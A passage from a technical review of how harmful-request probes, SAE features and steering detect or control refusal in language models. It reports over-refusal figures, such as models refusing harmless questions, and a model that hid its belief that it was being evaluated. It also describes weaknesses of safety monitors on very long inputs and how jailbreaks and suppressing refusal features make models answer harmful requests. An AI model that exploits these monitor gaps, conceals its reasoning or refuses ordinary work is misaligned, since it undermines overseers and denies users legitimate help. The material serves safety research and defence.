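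Altering the prompts can change a detector's decisions while barely changing its AUROC. When Mei and Ma put Gemma's prompts in a format wrapper, the AUROC fell only from 0.941 to 0.935, but 8.0% of the decisions changed. Some of those changes corrected earlier mistakes, so the error rate did not rise by the full 8.0 percentage points.

This is partly because an alteration can shift the scores of both classes in the same direction. On Gemma, added context and wrappers raised the probe's raw score more than the local edits did, and the difference was 0.34 on harmless prompts and 0.37 on harmful ones. Suppose the threshold is 1, a harmless prompt scores 0.8 and a harmful one scores 1.5. Adding 0.35 to both scores doesn't change their order, so the AUROC stays the same, but the harmless prompt now scores 1.15 and triggers a false alarm.

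### Features that shift repeatedly

Mei and Ma also wanted to know which features were behind the changed decisions. They compared each feature's value at the same word of the original and altered requests, using five altered versions of each prompt. Their method, the redistribution sensitivity score, works as follows:

1. Find the 400 features with the largest average change, ignoring its direction.
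2. Keep those that change in at least four of the five versions, with at least 80% of the changes in the same direction.
3. From these, select up to 20 with the largest average change.

For example, a feature that changes by +2, +3, +1, 0 and +2 qualifies, with an average absolute change of 1.6. A feature that changes by +4, −4, +4, −4 and +4 has a larger average absolute change of 4 but fails, because only three of its five changes are in the same direction.

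On ten other versions of each prompt, the selected features also shifted in the expected direction about 87% of the time on both models, compared with about 80% for features chosen only by the size of their changes.

To predict which decisions would fail, Mei and Ma started with the margin, the distance between a correctly classified prompt's score and the threshold. Prompts with small margins fail more easily. They then multiplied the average shift of each selected feature by its weight in the probe, which gives the feature's effect on the margin. If a prompt has a margin of 1.0 and its selected features reduce it by 1.3, the estimate is −0.3 and the method predicts a failure. If the reduction is only 0.2, the decision should stay correct.

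They counted a failure when the probe got an unaltered prompt right but misclassified at least two of the ten other versions. These are the AUROCs for predicting such failures:

| Information used | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original margin | 0.863 | 0.901 |
| Original margin and shifts in the selected features | 0.935 | 0.958 |
| Original margin and shifts in all the probe's features | 0.965 | 0.964 |

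About 20 features therefore provided most of the improvement available from all 415 or 862. The size of the shifts alone correlated only weakly with the loss of margin. A large shift in a feature with little weight does little harm, and shifts in different features can cancel out.

The method is useful for auditing a probe but can't provide a live warning, because calculating the margin requires the correct label. Mei and Ma also tried using it to improve training. They added 6,000 altered prompts to the training set, favouring those with large feature shifts, but this didn't consistently give a higher AUROC than choosing them at random.

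Mei and Ma show that a probe on SAE features can be unstable at a fixed threshold, but they didn't test a dense probe, so we can't tell whether the SAE causes the instability. Context and formatting also change the raw activations, so a dense probe might reverse just as many decisions. Training one on the same 1,200 prompts, with the same 5% target, would show whether it does.

### Short training prompts and very long inputs

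*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes use raw activations from a middle layer rather than SAE features. Google DeepMind used the findings when it deployed misuse probes in user-facing versions of Gemini.

The team chose thresholds by minimising a weighted average of error rates on validation data. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. With one dataset of each kind, a lower threshold that raises the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic by 0.1 percentage points is worthwhile only if it catches more than one additional percentage point of attacks. The team gave ordinary traffic a large weight because attacks are rare. Harmless security questions, such as how a famous data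 breach worked, closely resemble attacks, and the team considered occasional alarms on them acceptable.

The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts but also tested them on long prompts that contained whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. An attention probe missed 10% of attacks in short prompts but 88% in long ones. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99% of attacks in long prompts, because a few suspicious sentences hardly affect an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens.

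Using only the highest-scoring tokens solves that problem but can cause false alarms on long prompts. One such probe caught every long attack but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, compared with 1.1% of harmless short ones. A longer prompt has more tokens that could cross the threshold by chance. Suppose each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing it, independently of the others. A 1,000-token prompt then has a 0.1% chance of causing a false alarm, while a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance.

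The team's chosen design takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. On long prompts, it flagged 1.2% of harmless ones and missed 3.0% of attacks. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts gave a similar overall error but raised the training cost 22-fold.

The selected probe still missed 8.6% of short attacks and flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. If one short prompt in 1,000 were an attack, only about 12% of the probe's alarms on short prompts would be correct. All the classifiers in the study, including the language models, had difficulty with attacks that disguised the request. These figures come from test sets, so they don't show how the deployed probes perform on Gemini's traffic.

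### What each detector costs to run

The choice of detector also depends on what it costs to check every query. Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion parameters and needs roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token. Its activations have 4,096 numbers, and the SAE that Mei and Ma used has 32,768 features. This allows a rough comparison:

| Detector | Multiplications per token | Addition to the model's own cost |
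|---|---|---|
| Dense linear probe | 4,096 | 0.00005% |
| Linear probe on 20 SAE features | about 82,000 | 0.001% |
| Linear probe on 862 SAE features | about 3.5 million | 0.04% |
| Full SAE encoder and linear probe | about 134 million | 1.7% |
| Separate guard model with 8 billion parameters | about 8 billion | 100% |

The full SAE encoder takes about 33,000 times as much compute as the dense probe, but still far less than running a second language model. A sparse probe can take much less compute than the full encoder, because a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE computes each feature separately and the operator can skip features the probe doesn't use. This shortcut doesn't work directly for a TopK SAE, where whether a feature stays active depends on the values of all the others.

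The compute needed to run SAE probes is therefore a fairly weak argument against them. The development work may matter more, since someone has to train an SAE for the model and may have to train another when the model changes. A dense probe also needs retraining, but that takes far less work. A guard model takes a lot of compute to run, but it reads text rather than activations, so it can keep working when the company replaces the model it protects.

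### Passing doubtful cases to a larger model

An operator can combine a low-compute probe with a high-compute classifier in a cascade, which runs the classifier on only some of the traffic. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. Prompts that score below the lower threshold pass, those above the upper one trigger an alarm, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the rest.

On the team's weighted error measure, Flash alone scored 2.04% and the selected probe scored 2.64%, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. A cascade that sent about 8% of queries to Flash had a lower error than either, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. The team also reports that a cascade can beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

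Anthropic uses a similar arrangement to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An earlier version of its safeguards, called constitutional classifiers, increased compute use by 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a replacement that screens every exchange with a linear probe on the model's activations. Flagged exchanges go to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language-model classifier.

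In an intermediate version without probes, a small language model screened all the traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger classifier that used three times as much compute per exchange. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit per exchange, screening uses 0.33 units and the second stage adds an average of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Screening therefore accounted for about 77% of the total, and a probe can do it with almost no compute. The final system uses about an eighth as much compute as this intermediate version, and less than a fortieth as much as the single classifier that Cunningham and colleagues used as their baseline.

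The probe's training also has to account for false alarms on single tokens. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe must produce a score while the model is still writing. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's scores over a sliding window of tokens, so that one unusually high value can't cause a harmless exchange to be flagged.

The team tested the final system in a shadow deployment, where it scored production traffic without intervening. It flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the earlier system. Real traffic is good for measuring the flag rate because most of it is harmless and nobody has to label it to count the alarms. For earlier versions, the team similarly set thresholds to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

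A flag rate doesn't show how many alarms were correct or how many harmful exchanges the system missed. If one exchange in 1,000 were harmful, a system that flags one in 2,000 would miss at least half of them, although requests for weapons of mass destruction are presumably much rarer than that. Cunningham and colleagues tested protection separately by paying people to try to defeat the system. In more than 1,700 hours, nobody found a single method that got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. This is good evidence that the system is hard to defeat, but it doesn't estimate recall on real traffic.

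### SAE probes for personal data

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both screen traffic with probes on raw activations. The clearest example of SAE probes in production is a detector that Goodfire, an interpretability company, and Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, built in 2025. It finds personally identifiable information, such as names and addresses, in the text that Rakuten's AI agents handle, so Rakuten can filter that information out before further processing.

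Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports that SAE probes for personal data transferred from synthetic training data to real data much better than other probes did. Smith and colleagues found the opposite for harmful intent. One possible reason is that personal data is a simpler target. A name or phone number occupies a few identifiable tokens, and an SAE may well have features for them, while harmful intent can depend on the meaning of a whole request. The result is evidence that SAE probes can work better for some deployed tasks, although it comes from a company that sells interpretability tools.

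Goodfire also reports that the SAE probes cost 15 to 500 times less than using a language model as a judge and perform comparably. Dense probes are even cheaper, so the saving is not specific to SAEs.

Personal data may also be more common in messages than unsafe content is in queries. If one message in ten contained personal data, a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of about 92%, compared with 9% when one query in 1,000 is unsafe.

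### Monitors that turn activity into text

All of the detectors above look for something their designers specified in advance. Anthropic also wants monitors that reveal what a model is "thinking" when nobody has trained a probe for it. Lindsey says this has become more urgent because reading a model's written reasoning may catch fewer problems than it used to. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

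*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates a language model's internal activations into text. The tool starts with two copies of that model. One is trained to turn an activation into a written description, and the other is trained to rebuild the activation from that description. During Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Independent methods supported these findings.

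As with an SAE, training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. Writing a 100-token description takes roughly as much computation as generating 100 tokens with the original model, so describing the activation at every token would multiply the computation needed to run the model by about 100. A monitor of this kind would have to describe only a sample of activations, or only those selected by a detector that uses less computation.

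A person or another model must also read each description and decide whether to raise an alarm, and that decision has its own false-positive rate. If one conversation in 1,000 contains the unwanted behaviour, a reader who wrongly flags 1% of the others will raise about ten false alarms for every real case.

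## Refusal as distinct from recognising harm

A model can recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it, or refuse a request that is harmless. Harmful intent, as defined earlier, depends only on the request, so refusal needs a separate label. Researchers looking for "refusal features" have often used prompts on which the two labels coincide, so it is hard to tell whether the features they found track refusal or harmful intent.

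### Two labels, four combinations

| | The model refuses | The model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Asked how best to destroy the boss's car, the model declines. | The same request arrives inside a role-play jailbreak, and the model gives advice. |
| Harmless request | Asked how to kill a Python process, the model declines to help with violence. | Asked how to bake bread, the model gives a recipe. |

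A harm detector and a refusal detector should both flag the refused car request, and neither should flag the answered bread request. Only the harm detector should flag the successful jailbreak, where the model answered a harmful request. The harmless Python question that the model refused should trigger only the refusal detector.

Suppose a test set has 100 harmful requests that the model refused and 100 harmless ones that it answered. A perfect harm detector would also predict every refusal correctly, so the test can't show whether a feature detects harm or refusal. If we add 20 successful jailbreaks and 20 over-refusals, the harm detector's accuracy at predicting refusal falls to 83% (200 of 240), because it gets all 40 added prompts wrong.

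A model can refuse harmless prompts even when a harm probe scores them low. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a small Qwen model refused 59% of harmless prompts with alarming wording, although their harm probe score was only 0.23.

Refusal labels are specific to each model, because a jailbreak that works on one model may fail on another. Anyone studying refusal has to collect responses from the model in question, whereas labels for harmful intent can be reused across models.

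Refusal rates alone are not enough to determine whether a model recognises harm. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) argues that if a model refuses fewer prompts when they are encoded, it may no longer recognise the harm, or it may recognise the harm without acting on it. Better safety data might fix the first problem, while the second requires repairing the link between recognition and refusal.

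### Deciding whether a response is a refusal

Phrase matching is the simplest way to score refusals. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, counted a response as a refusal if it contained any of 12 phrases, such as "I'm sorry", "As an AI" or "I cannot". For quicker checks, they added up the probabilities of the tokens that usually begin a refusal, without generating a response. For the Gemma and Llama models, the only such token was "I".

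Phrase matching scores this invented response to the Python question as a refusal because it contains "I'm sorry" and "I can't", even though it answers the question: "I'm sorry your script has frozen. Find its process number and run the kill command on it. I can't tell whether it has unsaved work, so check first." The first-token method would probably misclassify it too.

The opposite error is also possible, because a model can refuse without using any of the 12 phrases. For example, it might respond to the question about the boss's car with "Damaging a car is a crime, and a union representative could help you more." Arditi and colleagues give a real example of a response that used a refusal phrase but then provided harmful content. They therefore added a separate safety score from Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe.

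A safety score can't replace a refusal label. Explaining how to kill a Python process and declining to explain it are both safe responses, so the score doesn't show whether the model refused. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to argue that refusal needs its own classifier.

The example is typical of XSTest, a benchmark that Röttger and colleagues published in 2023 to measure over-refusal. Its safe prompts fall into ten categories, including words with two meanings, figurative language, definitions and historical events. It also includes plainly unsafe prompts, so that a model can't do well by answering everything. The two main results are the shares of safe and unsafe prompts that a model refuses. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) found that Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refused 21.6% of the safe prompts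 and 90.5% of the unsafe ones. XSTest therefore provides many examples of over-refusal, but its unsafe prompts are direct requests rather than jailbreaks.

WildGuard is both a moderation model and a collection of about 92,000 labelled examples. Separate labels record whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. The prompts include harmful and harmless requests, each in plain and jailbreak-style wording. Rao and colleagues told language models to refuse or to comply, so the collection includes both refusals and compliant responses for harmful and harmless prompts alike. This is useful for training and testing a text classifier. But because the researchers told the models what to do, the responses don't show which prompts a given model would refuse by itself.

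Three people labelled each of 1,725 prompt-response pairs for the WildGuard test set. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.72 for refusal, 0.55 for harmful prompts and 0.50 for harmful responses. People evidently find it easier to agree on whether a model refused than on whether a prompt or response was harmful.

Rao and colleagues also compared ways of detecting refusals in responses to XSTest prompts. These are the F1 scores, in percent:

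| Method | All prompts | Harmful prompts only |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 71.0 | 70.2 |
| Llama Guard 2, counting every safe response as a refusal | 64.1 | 85.0 |
| WildGuard model | 92.8 | 93.4 |
| GPT-4 with a suitable prompt | 98.1 | 95.4 |

Counting safe responses as refusals works fairly well on harmful prompts, where a safe response usually is a refusal. It works much worse when the test includes harmless prompts, because it also counts ordinary helpful answers as refusals.

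Judge models do much better than phrase matching, but their results depend on how their instructions define refusal. The XSTest instructions for judges distinguish full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, and count any direct attempt to answer as compliance, however inaccurate the answer is. O'Brien and colleagues counted partial refusals as full ones, which raises the refusal rate.

Automated judges can also misclassify broken text. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows cases where Llama Guard and phrase matching both registered a successful jailbreak although the model had produced nothing useful. One response only repeated the word "the". A classifier from HarmBench, which checks whether the response carries out the harmful request, classified these cases correctly.

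Steering can damage a model's output, which makes refusal scores harder to interpret. When He and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B with a random feature, its refusal score on unsafe XSTest prompts, measured by phrase matching, fell from 68.5% to 2.3%. They attribute the drop to general disruption, but the score alone would be equally consistent with a model that had become willing to help.

### The dense refusal direction

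Much of the work on refusal features starts from the refusal direction r, which is the difference in average activations between harmful and harmless instructions. The attention-head detector used the same difference. Arditi and colleagues found r in 2024 from 128 instructions of each kind, without an SAE.

They calculated r at each layer and each formatting token after the instruction, then used validation prompts to choose the version with the best effect on refusal. In 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, adding r made the model refuse harmless requests, and removing r made it refuse harmful requests much less often.

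The direction therefore affects refusal, but this doesn't show what it represents. Adding r made Gemma 7B refuse to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Perhaps r triggers the refusal and the model then generates a reason for it, or perhaps r makes the model classify yoga as harmful, which leads it to refuse. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction could represent "harm" or "danger".

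The choice of prompts contributes to this ambiguity. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, one for harm and one for refusal. If refused harmful prompts are at (1, 1) and answered harmless ones are at (0, 0), the difference between their averages is (1, 1), which mixes harm and refusal equally. Suppose the dataset also includes successful jailbreaks at (1, 0) and over-refusals at (0, 1), with equal numbers of all four types. The refused prompts then average (0.5, 1) and the answered ones (0.5, 0), a difference of (0, 1), which is refusal alone. The difference between the harmful and harmless averages is (1, 0), which is harm alone.

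In validation and testing, Arditi and colleagues discarded harmful prompts that the model seemed likely to answer and harmless ones that it seemed likely to refuse. This makes the effect of an intervention easier to measure, but it removes the prompts that researchers could use to distinguish harm from refusal.

Later studies found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. According to *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhao and colleagues reported in 2025 that models represent harmfulness at the last token of the instruction and refusal at later tokens. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found a cosine similarity of 0.16 between the two directions in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are perpendicular.

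*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a similar separation between recognising harm and refusing in a multilingual model. Activations for harmful and harmless prompts differed most at layer 9, while the change in activations that accompanies refusal kept growing into the late layers. The cosine similarity between the harmful–harmless difference and the refusal change was at most 0.10 in absolute value at every layer. This could explain why a model that detects harm in many languages refuses more reliably in some than in others.

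Models may also differ in what triggers a refusal. Of the four models in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, two seemed to refuse on the basis of harm and one on broader moral content, while the trigger for the fourth was unclear. Only the result for OLMo rests on a causal test. So a feature that drives refusal in one model may have no exact counterpart in another.

### Three ways to find refusal features

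The most direct method is to look for features that are active while the model refuses. For their single hacking request, He and colleagues measured how often and how strongly each feature was active on the refusal's tokens. O'Brien and colleagues used one response in which the model refused to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail, and found 52 features that were active on at least two of its tokens. This method needs almost no data, but the resulting list will include features for apologies, formal language and anything else in that one response.

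Using many prompts removes some of these accidents. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) scores each feature by the difference between two shares:

score = (share of refused harmful prompts on which it is active) − (share of answered harmless prompts on which it is active)

The method excludes jailbreaks and over-refusals as anomalies. A feature that is active on 90% of the refused harmful prompts and 5% of the answered harmless ones scores 0.85 whether it represents harm or refusal, so the method has to be followed by an intervention to determine which.

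A second approach keeps the features whose directions dⱼ have the highest cosine similarity to the dense refusal direction r. This builds on what Arditi and colleagues showed about r, but if r mixes harm with refusal, the selected features will too.

The third approach estimates each feature's causal effect. Take a harmful prompt that the model refuses and a matching harmless one, such as a request for the steps to build a bomb and a request for the steps to build a cake. Activation patching replaces one feature's value on the first prompt with its value on the second and measures how much the probability of a refusal changes. Doing this for every feature takes too long, so attribution patching uses an approximation:

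effect ≈ (change in the feature's value) × (change in the output per unit of the feature)

If the feature's activation falls from 4 to 0, and each unit adds 0.05 to the probability that the response starts with "I", the estimated drop in that probability is 0.2. This measures only the first token, though, and many responses that begin with "I" aren't refusals.

### From harm features to refusal features

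In May 2025, Yeo and colleagues combined the last two methods in a study of the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used public SAEs that Google and another research group had trained on the base versions. As a check, they finetuned some of the Gemma SAEs on chat data. The cosine similarity between the refusal direction and its reconstruction was 0.86 with the original SAEs and 0.98 after finetuning, so the original SAEs lost a little of the refusal direction.

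Their search worked as follows:

1. In every layer, find the ten features whose directions are closest to the dense refusal direction.
2. Use attribution patching to estimate how much each of these features affects the first token of the response, averaging the slope over ten intermediate values.
3. Keep the 20 features with the largest estimated effect across all layers.

On Gemma, attribution patching alone often selected features for unrelated things such as creativity or programming syntax. Similarity alone worked on Llama but not on Gemma. Combining the two methods found features whose suppression made both models produce harmful responses much more often. Yeo and colleagues tested the features on the same prompts they had used to select them, so this result shows that a small set of features can control refusal, but not that the same set works on new prompts.

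Yeo and colleagues then used seven categories of harmful request, such as fraud and physical harm, to separate refusal from harm. Seven features on Gemma and ten on Llama appeared for every category. The researchers called these refusal features and the rest, which appeared for only some categories, harm features. Suppressing the refusal features reduced refusal more than suppressing the harm features did, even on requests from the harm features' own category.

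Suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% on Gemma and 51% on Llama. Suppressing 100 times as many randomly chosen features reduced it by only 5% on Gemma and 19% on Llama. This is good evidence that the harm features act earlier in the computation and influence the refusal features.

The names are less secure. A feature for harm in general would also appear in all seven categories, and this method would call it a refusal feature. Successful jailbreaks provide a better test. Yeo and colleagues took prompts from WildJailbreak whose wording hid the harm, had GPT-4o restate them plainly, and kept the cases where the model refused the plain version. They then measured how much lower the features' activity was on the disguised version:

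| | Gemma, refusal features | Gemma, harm features | Llama, refusal features | Llama, harm features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak succeeded | 73% lower | 49% lower | 40% lower | 10% lower |
| Jailbreak failed | 18% lower | 30% lower | 10% lower | 5% lower |

On Llama, the activity of the harm features barely changed when a jailbreak succeeded, while the refusal features became much less active, which supports the names given to the two groups. On Gemma, both groups became less active, perhaps because the disguised wording also made the harm harder to recognise. Harmless prompts that the model refuses would be a useful further test, since a feature for general harm should be inactive on them and a refusal feature should be active.

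### A classifier that was right about refusal

Yeo and colleagues also tested whether the refusal features help a classifier with unfamiliar prompts. They trained probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on new plain harmful prompts and on jailbreaks that had succeeded. For a successful jailbreak, they counted "harmless" as the correct answer, because the model had not refused. These are the shares of correct answers:

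| Model | Probe | Plain harmful prompts | Successful jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Dense | 85% | 52% |
| Gemma | Random baseline | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma | Refusal features | 88% | 85% |
| Llama | Dense | 97% | 3% |
| Llama | Random baseline | 99% | 1% |
| Llama | Refusal features | 83% | 66% |

The probe on refusal features did much better than the dense probe, and Yeo and colleagues conclude that sparse features give a clearer signal on unfamiliar prompts. But the probes were scored on predicting refusal, not on recognising harm. A company that wanted to block harmful requests would count "harmful" as the correct answer for a successful jailbreak. By that standard, the dense probe on Llama classified 97% of the jailbreaks correctly, and the probe on refusal features only 34%.

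Every prompt in this test was harmful, so this result doesn't show that the dense probe is a good harm detector. The random baseline on Llama labelled nearly everything harmful and would score 99% by the same standard.

The result does show how ambiguous training data can affect what a probe learns. Harm and refusal mostly coincided in the training prompts, so a probe could learn either one. The dense probe had access to both signals and, on Llama, seems to have learned something closer to harm. The sparse probe could use only features that the researchers had already selected for their effect on refusal. A fairer baseline would be a dense probe trained on refusal labels, with some jailbreaks and over-refusals in the training set. Another would be the activation's component along the dense refusal direction, which Yeo and colleagues had already calculated. The comparison lacks these baselines,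 so the gain may come from choosing the right target rather than from using an SAE. The result is therefore compatible with Smith and colleagues' finding that sparse probes transfer worse than dense ones when the target is harmful intent.

### Predicting refusal and producing it

A feature predicts refusal if its value is higher when the model refuses. It produces refusal if changing its value, with the prompt held fixed, changes whether the model refuses. In an idealised case, three kinds of feature that all predict refusal on easy prompts would behave as follows:

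| Feature for | On a successful jailbreak | On an over-refused prompt | If raised on the bread prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Active | Inactive | May cause a refusal by activating refusal features |
| The decision to refuse | Inactive | Active | Causes a refusal |
| Apologetic wording | Inactive | Active | May only make the recipe more apologetic |

Jailbreaks and over-refusals can separate features that track harm from those that track the decision to refuse or the wording of a refusal, but only an intervention can separate the decision from the wording. O'Brien and colleagues intervened on their 52 features by fixing each one in turn at the same high value while Phi-3 Mini responded to 250 prompts from WildGuard. Without any change, the model refused 57.5% of the unsafe prompts. Only 13 of the 52 features increased that share, and only eight did so by more than three percentage points.

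All 52 features had been active during the same refusal, but their effects differed, so activity was a poor guide to causal effect. The strongest feature raised refusals of unsafe prompts to 97%, but it also raised refusals of safe prompts from about 6% to 65%. It evidently produces refusal whether or not a request is harmful. Another feature made the model discuss Western philosophy, and refusals of unsafe prompts fell to 34%. The test used the same strength for every feature, so some features with little effect might have had more at a different strength.

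*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives a more detailed example, though it compares refusals with wrong answers rather than harmful with harmless requests. The refusal direction split into several features for polite, official or apologetic language. The best predictor of refusal was a feature for a hedging phrase, but only a different feature, which promotes the opening word "As" (as in "As an AI"), produced the token that carried the causal effect.

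An intervention also needs a control, because changing any feature strongly enough can disrupt a model. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026), which studies neurons rather than SAE features, used random neurons from the same layers as its control. These did not produce refusal, so the effect didn't come from changing those layers alone. Neurons chosen by either of two methods did produce refusal, although the two methods' top neurons had little overlap. A successful intervention therefore shows that the selected units can produce refusal, but not that they are the only ones that can.

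Raising a harm feature may also cause a refusal, so researchers need a further test to distinguish it from a feature for the decision to refuse. They can change the harm features while holding the refusal features at their original values. If the effect on refusal disappears, the harm features were acting through the refusal features. Yeo and colleagues found that, with the refusal features held fixed, the harm features had little effect on Llama's refusals. They had more effect on Gemma's, where harm features may also influence the response directly.

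## Comparing feature steering fairly with other steering

A feature that makes a model refuse could serve as a safety control, since an operator can turn it up without retraining. But an operator can also add a dense vector to the activations or put a warning in the prompt, and neither needs an SAE. Feature steering is the better choice only if it prevents more harm for the same loss in the model's other abilities. The first experiments measured that loss but made few such comparisons with the other methods.

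### The cost of clamping one feature

In November 2024, O'Brien and colleagues searched for refusal features in Phi-3 Mini. They also tried their method on Llama 3.1 8B. They clamped one feature at a time, holding it at a chosen value whatever the prompt. They then measured refusals on WildGuard prompts and accuracy on two tests unrelated to refusal, GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice general knowledge questions).

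| Setting | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 59.8% | 3.1% | 78.9% | 68.0% |
| First feature, clamped at 2.5 | 76.5% | 7.9% | 38.9% | 62.0% |
| First feature, clamped at 3 | 81.0% | 12.7% | 6.8% | 57.6% |
| Second feature, clamped at 2 | 76.5% | 8.5% | 76.6% | 63.4% |
| Second feature, clamped at 3 | 82.2% | 16.2% | 7.1% | 53.1% |

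Clamping the first feature at its higher setting raised refusals of unsafe prompts by 21 points and nearly destroyed the model's arithmetic. At the milder settings, the two features produced the same refusal rate, but GSM8K accuracy was 38.9% with one and 76.6% with the other. The loss therefore depends on which feature one clamps, not only on how much refusals increase. It also depends on how hard one clamps the feature, because the second feature ruined arithmetic too at a value of 3.

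The Phi-3 results were similar. The strongest setting, which made the model refuse nearly every unsafe prompt, cut MMLU accuracy from 69% to 36%. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the steered model's answers to the benchmarks, so over-refusal doesn't explain the drop. On MMLU, the steered model chose answer C far too often. Amplifying the philosophy feature from the same search could do even more damage, which suggests that the problem comes from clamping rather than refusal.

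O'Brien and colleagues mainly compared feature steering with a system prompt telling Phi-3 to be responsible. The prompt raised refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts only from 58% to 69.5%, but left MMLU and GSM8K within about a point of their original scores. A moderate clamp raised refusals to 90.7%, but lowered the GSM8K score from 82.5% to 70.0% and refused 41% of safe WildGuard prompts, compared with 18% for the system prompt. Neither method is clearly better on these figures, because the clamp refuses more unsafe prompts but also refuses more safe ones and reduces math performance. Their test with multi-turn attacks is also inconclusive, because attacks against the same system prompt succeeded 29% of the time in one set of results and 71% in another. They attribute this gap to the difficulty of using a language model as the judge.

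Gentler steering was more promising. Clamping two features at a third of the strongest value cut the success rate of attacks that append a machine-optimised suffix from 54% to 13%. MMLU scores fell by three points and GSM8K scores rose by two. However, the researchers had optimised the suffixes against the unsteered model, so an attacker who knew about the steering might find better ones.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried steering only when a classifier labelled the prompt unsafe. This avoided most of the damage on safe prompts and still raised the refusal rate on unsafe prompts to 86%. But an operator with such a classifier could refuse the flagged prompts outright, so this version of steering has to do better than that baseline.

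In June 2026, He and colleagues applied much the same method to Alibaba's Qwen3 models. On Qwen3-4B, adding one feature's direction raised refusals of unsafe XSTest prompts from 68.5% to 95.0%, and refusals of safe ones from 3.2% to 51.6%. They were trying to make the model refuse everything, and partly succeeded. The feature would be a poor safety control because it added more refusals of safe prompts than of unsafe ones. The feature they used on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B was more selective, raising refusals from 59.5% to 76.0% on unsafe prompts and from 4.4% to 9.6% on safe ones.

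Steering strength mattered here too. As He and colleagues increased it, refusals of unsafe prompts rose, peaked and then fell to almost nothing. They chose the best range using the same datasets they report results on, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is. They also didn't test arithmetic or knowledge. They used a dense refusal direction to choose the layer but report no steering with it. O'Brien and colleagues didn't compare against a dense vector either, so neither study shows whether steering with an SAE feature works better than steering with an ordinary vector.

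### AxBench and the reply

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared feature steering with other steering methods for 500 concepts on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The concepts came from the published labels of Google's SAE features. Each method had to bring a concept into the model's answers to ordinary instructions. A judge model gave every answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether the concept appeared, whether the answer followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 0 if any rating is 0, so a method can't score well by repeating the concept and ignoring the instruction.

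Prompting did best, followed by finetuning. SAE features did worse than a simple dense vector, and both were far behind prompting. The dense vector is the difference between average activations on texts with and without the concept. It had the advantage of labelled examples, whereas the SAE method just used the feature whose label had supplied the concept.

That last step may be why the SAEs lost. A feature's label usually summarises the texts on which the feature is active, and as the refusal experiments showed, activity is a poor guide to causal effect. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, distinguish input features, whose activity tracks patterns in the model's input, from output features, which have a recognisable effect on its output. They found that the same feature rarely scored high on both properties. After they removed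 features with low output scores, SAE steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples.

The reply makes a good case that AxBench underrated SAEs. But its approach makes SAEs less appealing in one way, because users can no longer find the matching feature by looking up a concept in a list of labels. Filtering also helps only where a suitable output feature exists, so users still need a different method for other concepts.

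### Why a fixed shift needs no SAE

Some simple algebra explains why so much depends on selection. As before, the SAE encodes an activation x as z and rebuilds it as x̂ = Dz + c. Let e = x − x̂ be the reconstruction error. Suppose an experimenter adds a fixed list of shifts s to the features, with zeros for every feature that should stay as it is, then decodes the result and adds the error back. The new activation is

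x′ = D(z + s) + c + e

= (Dz + c + e) + Ds

= x + Ds

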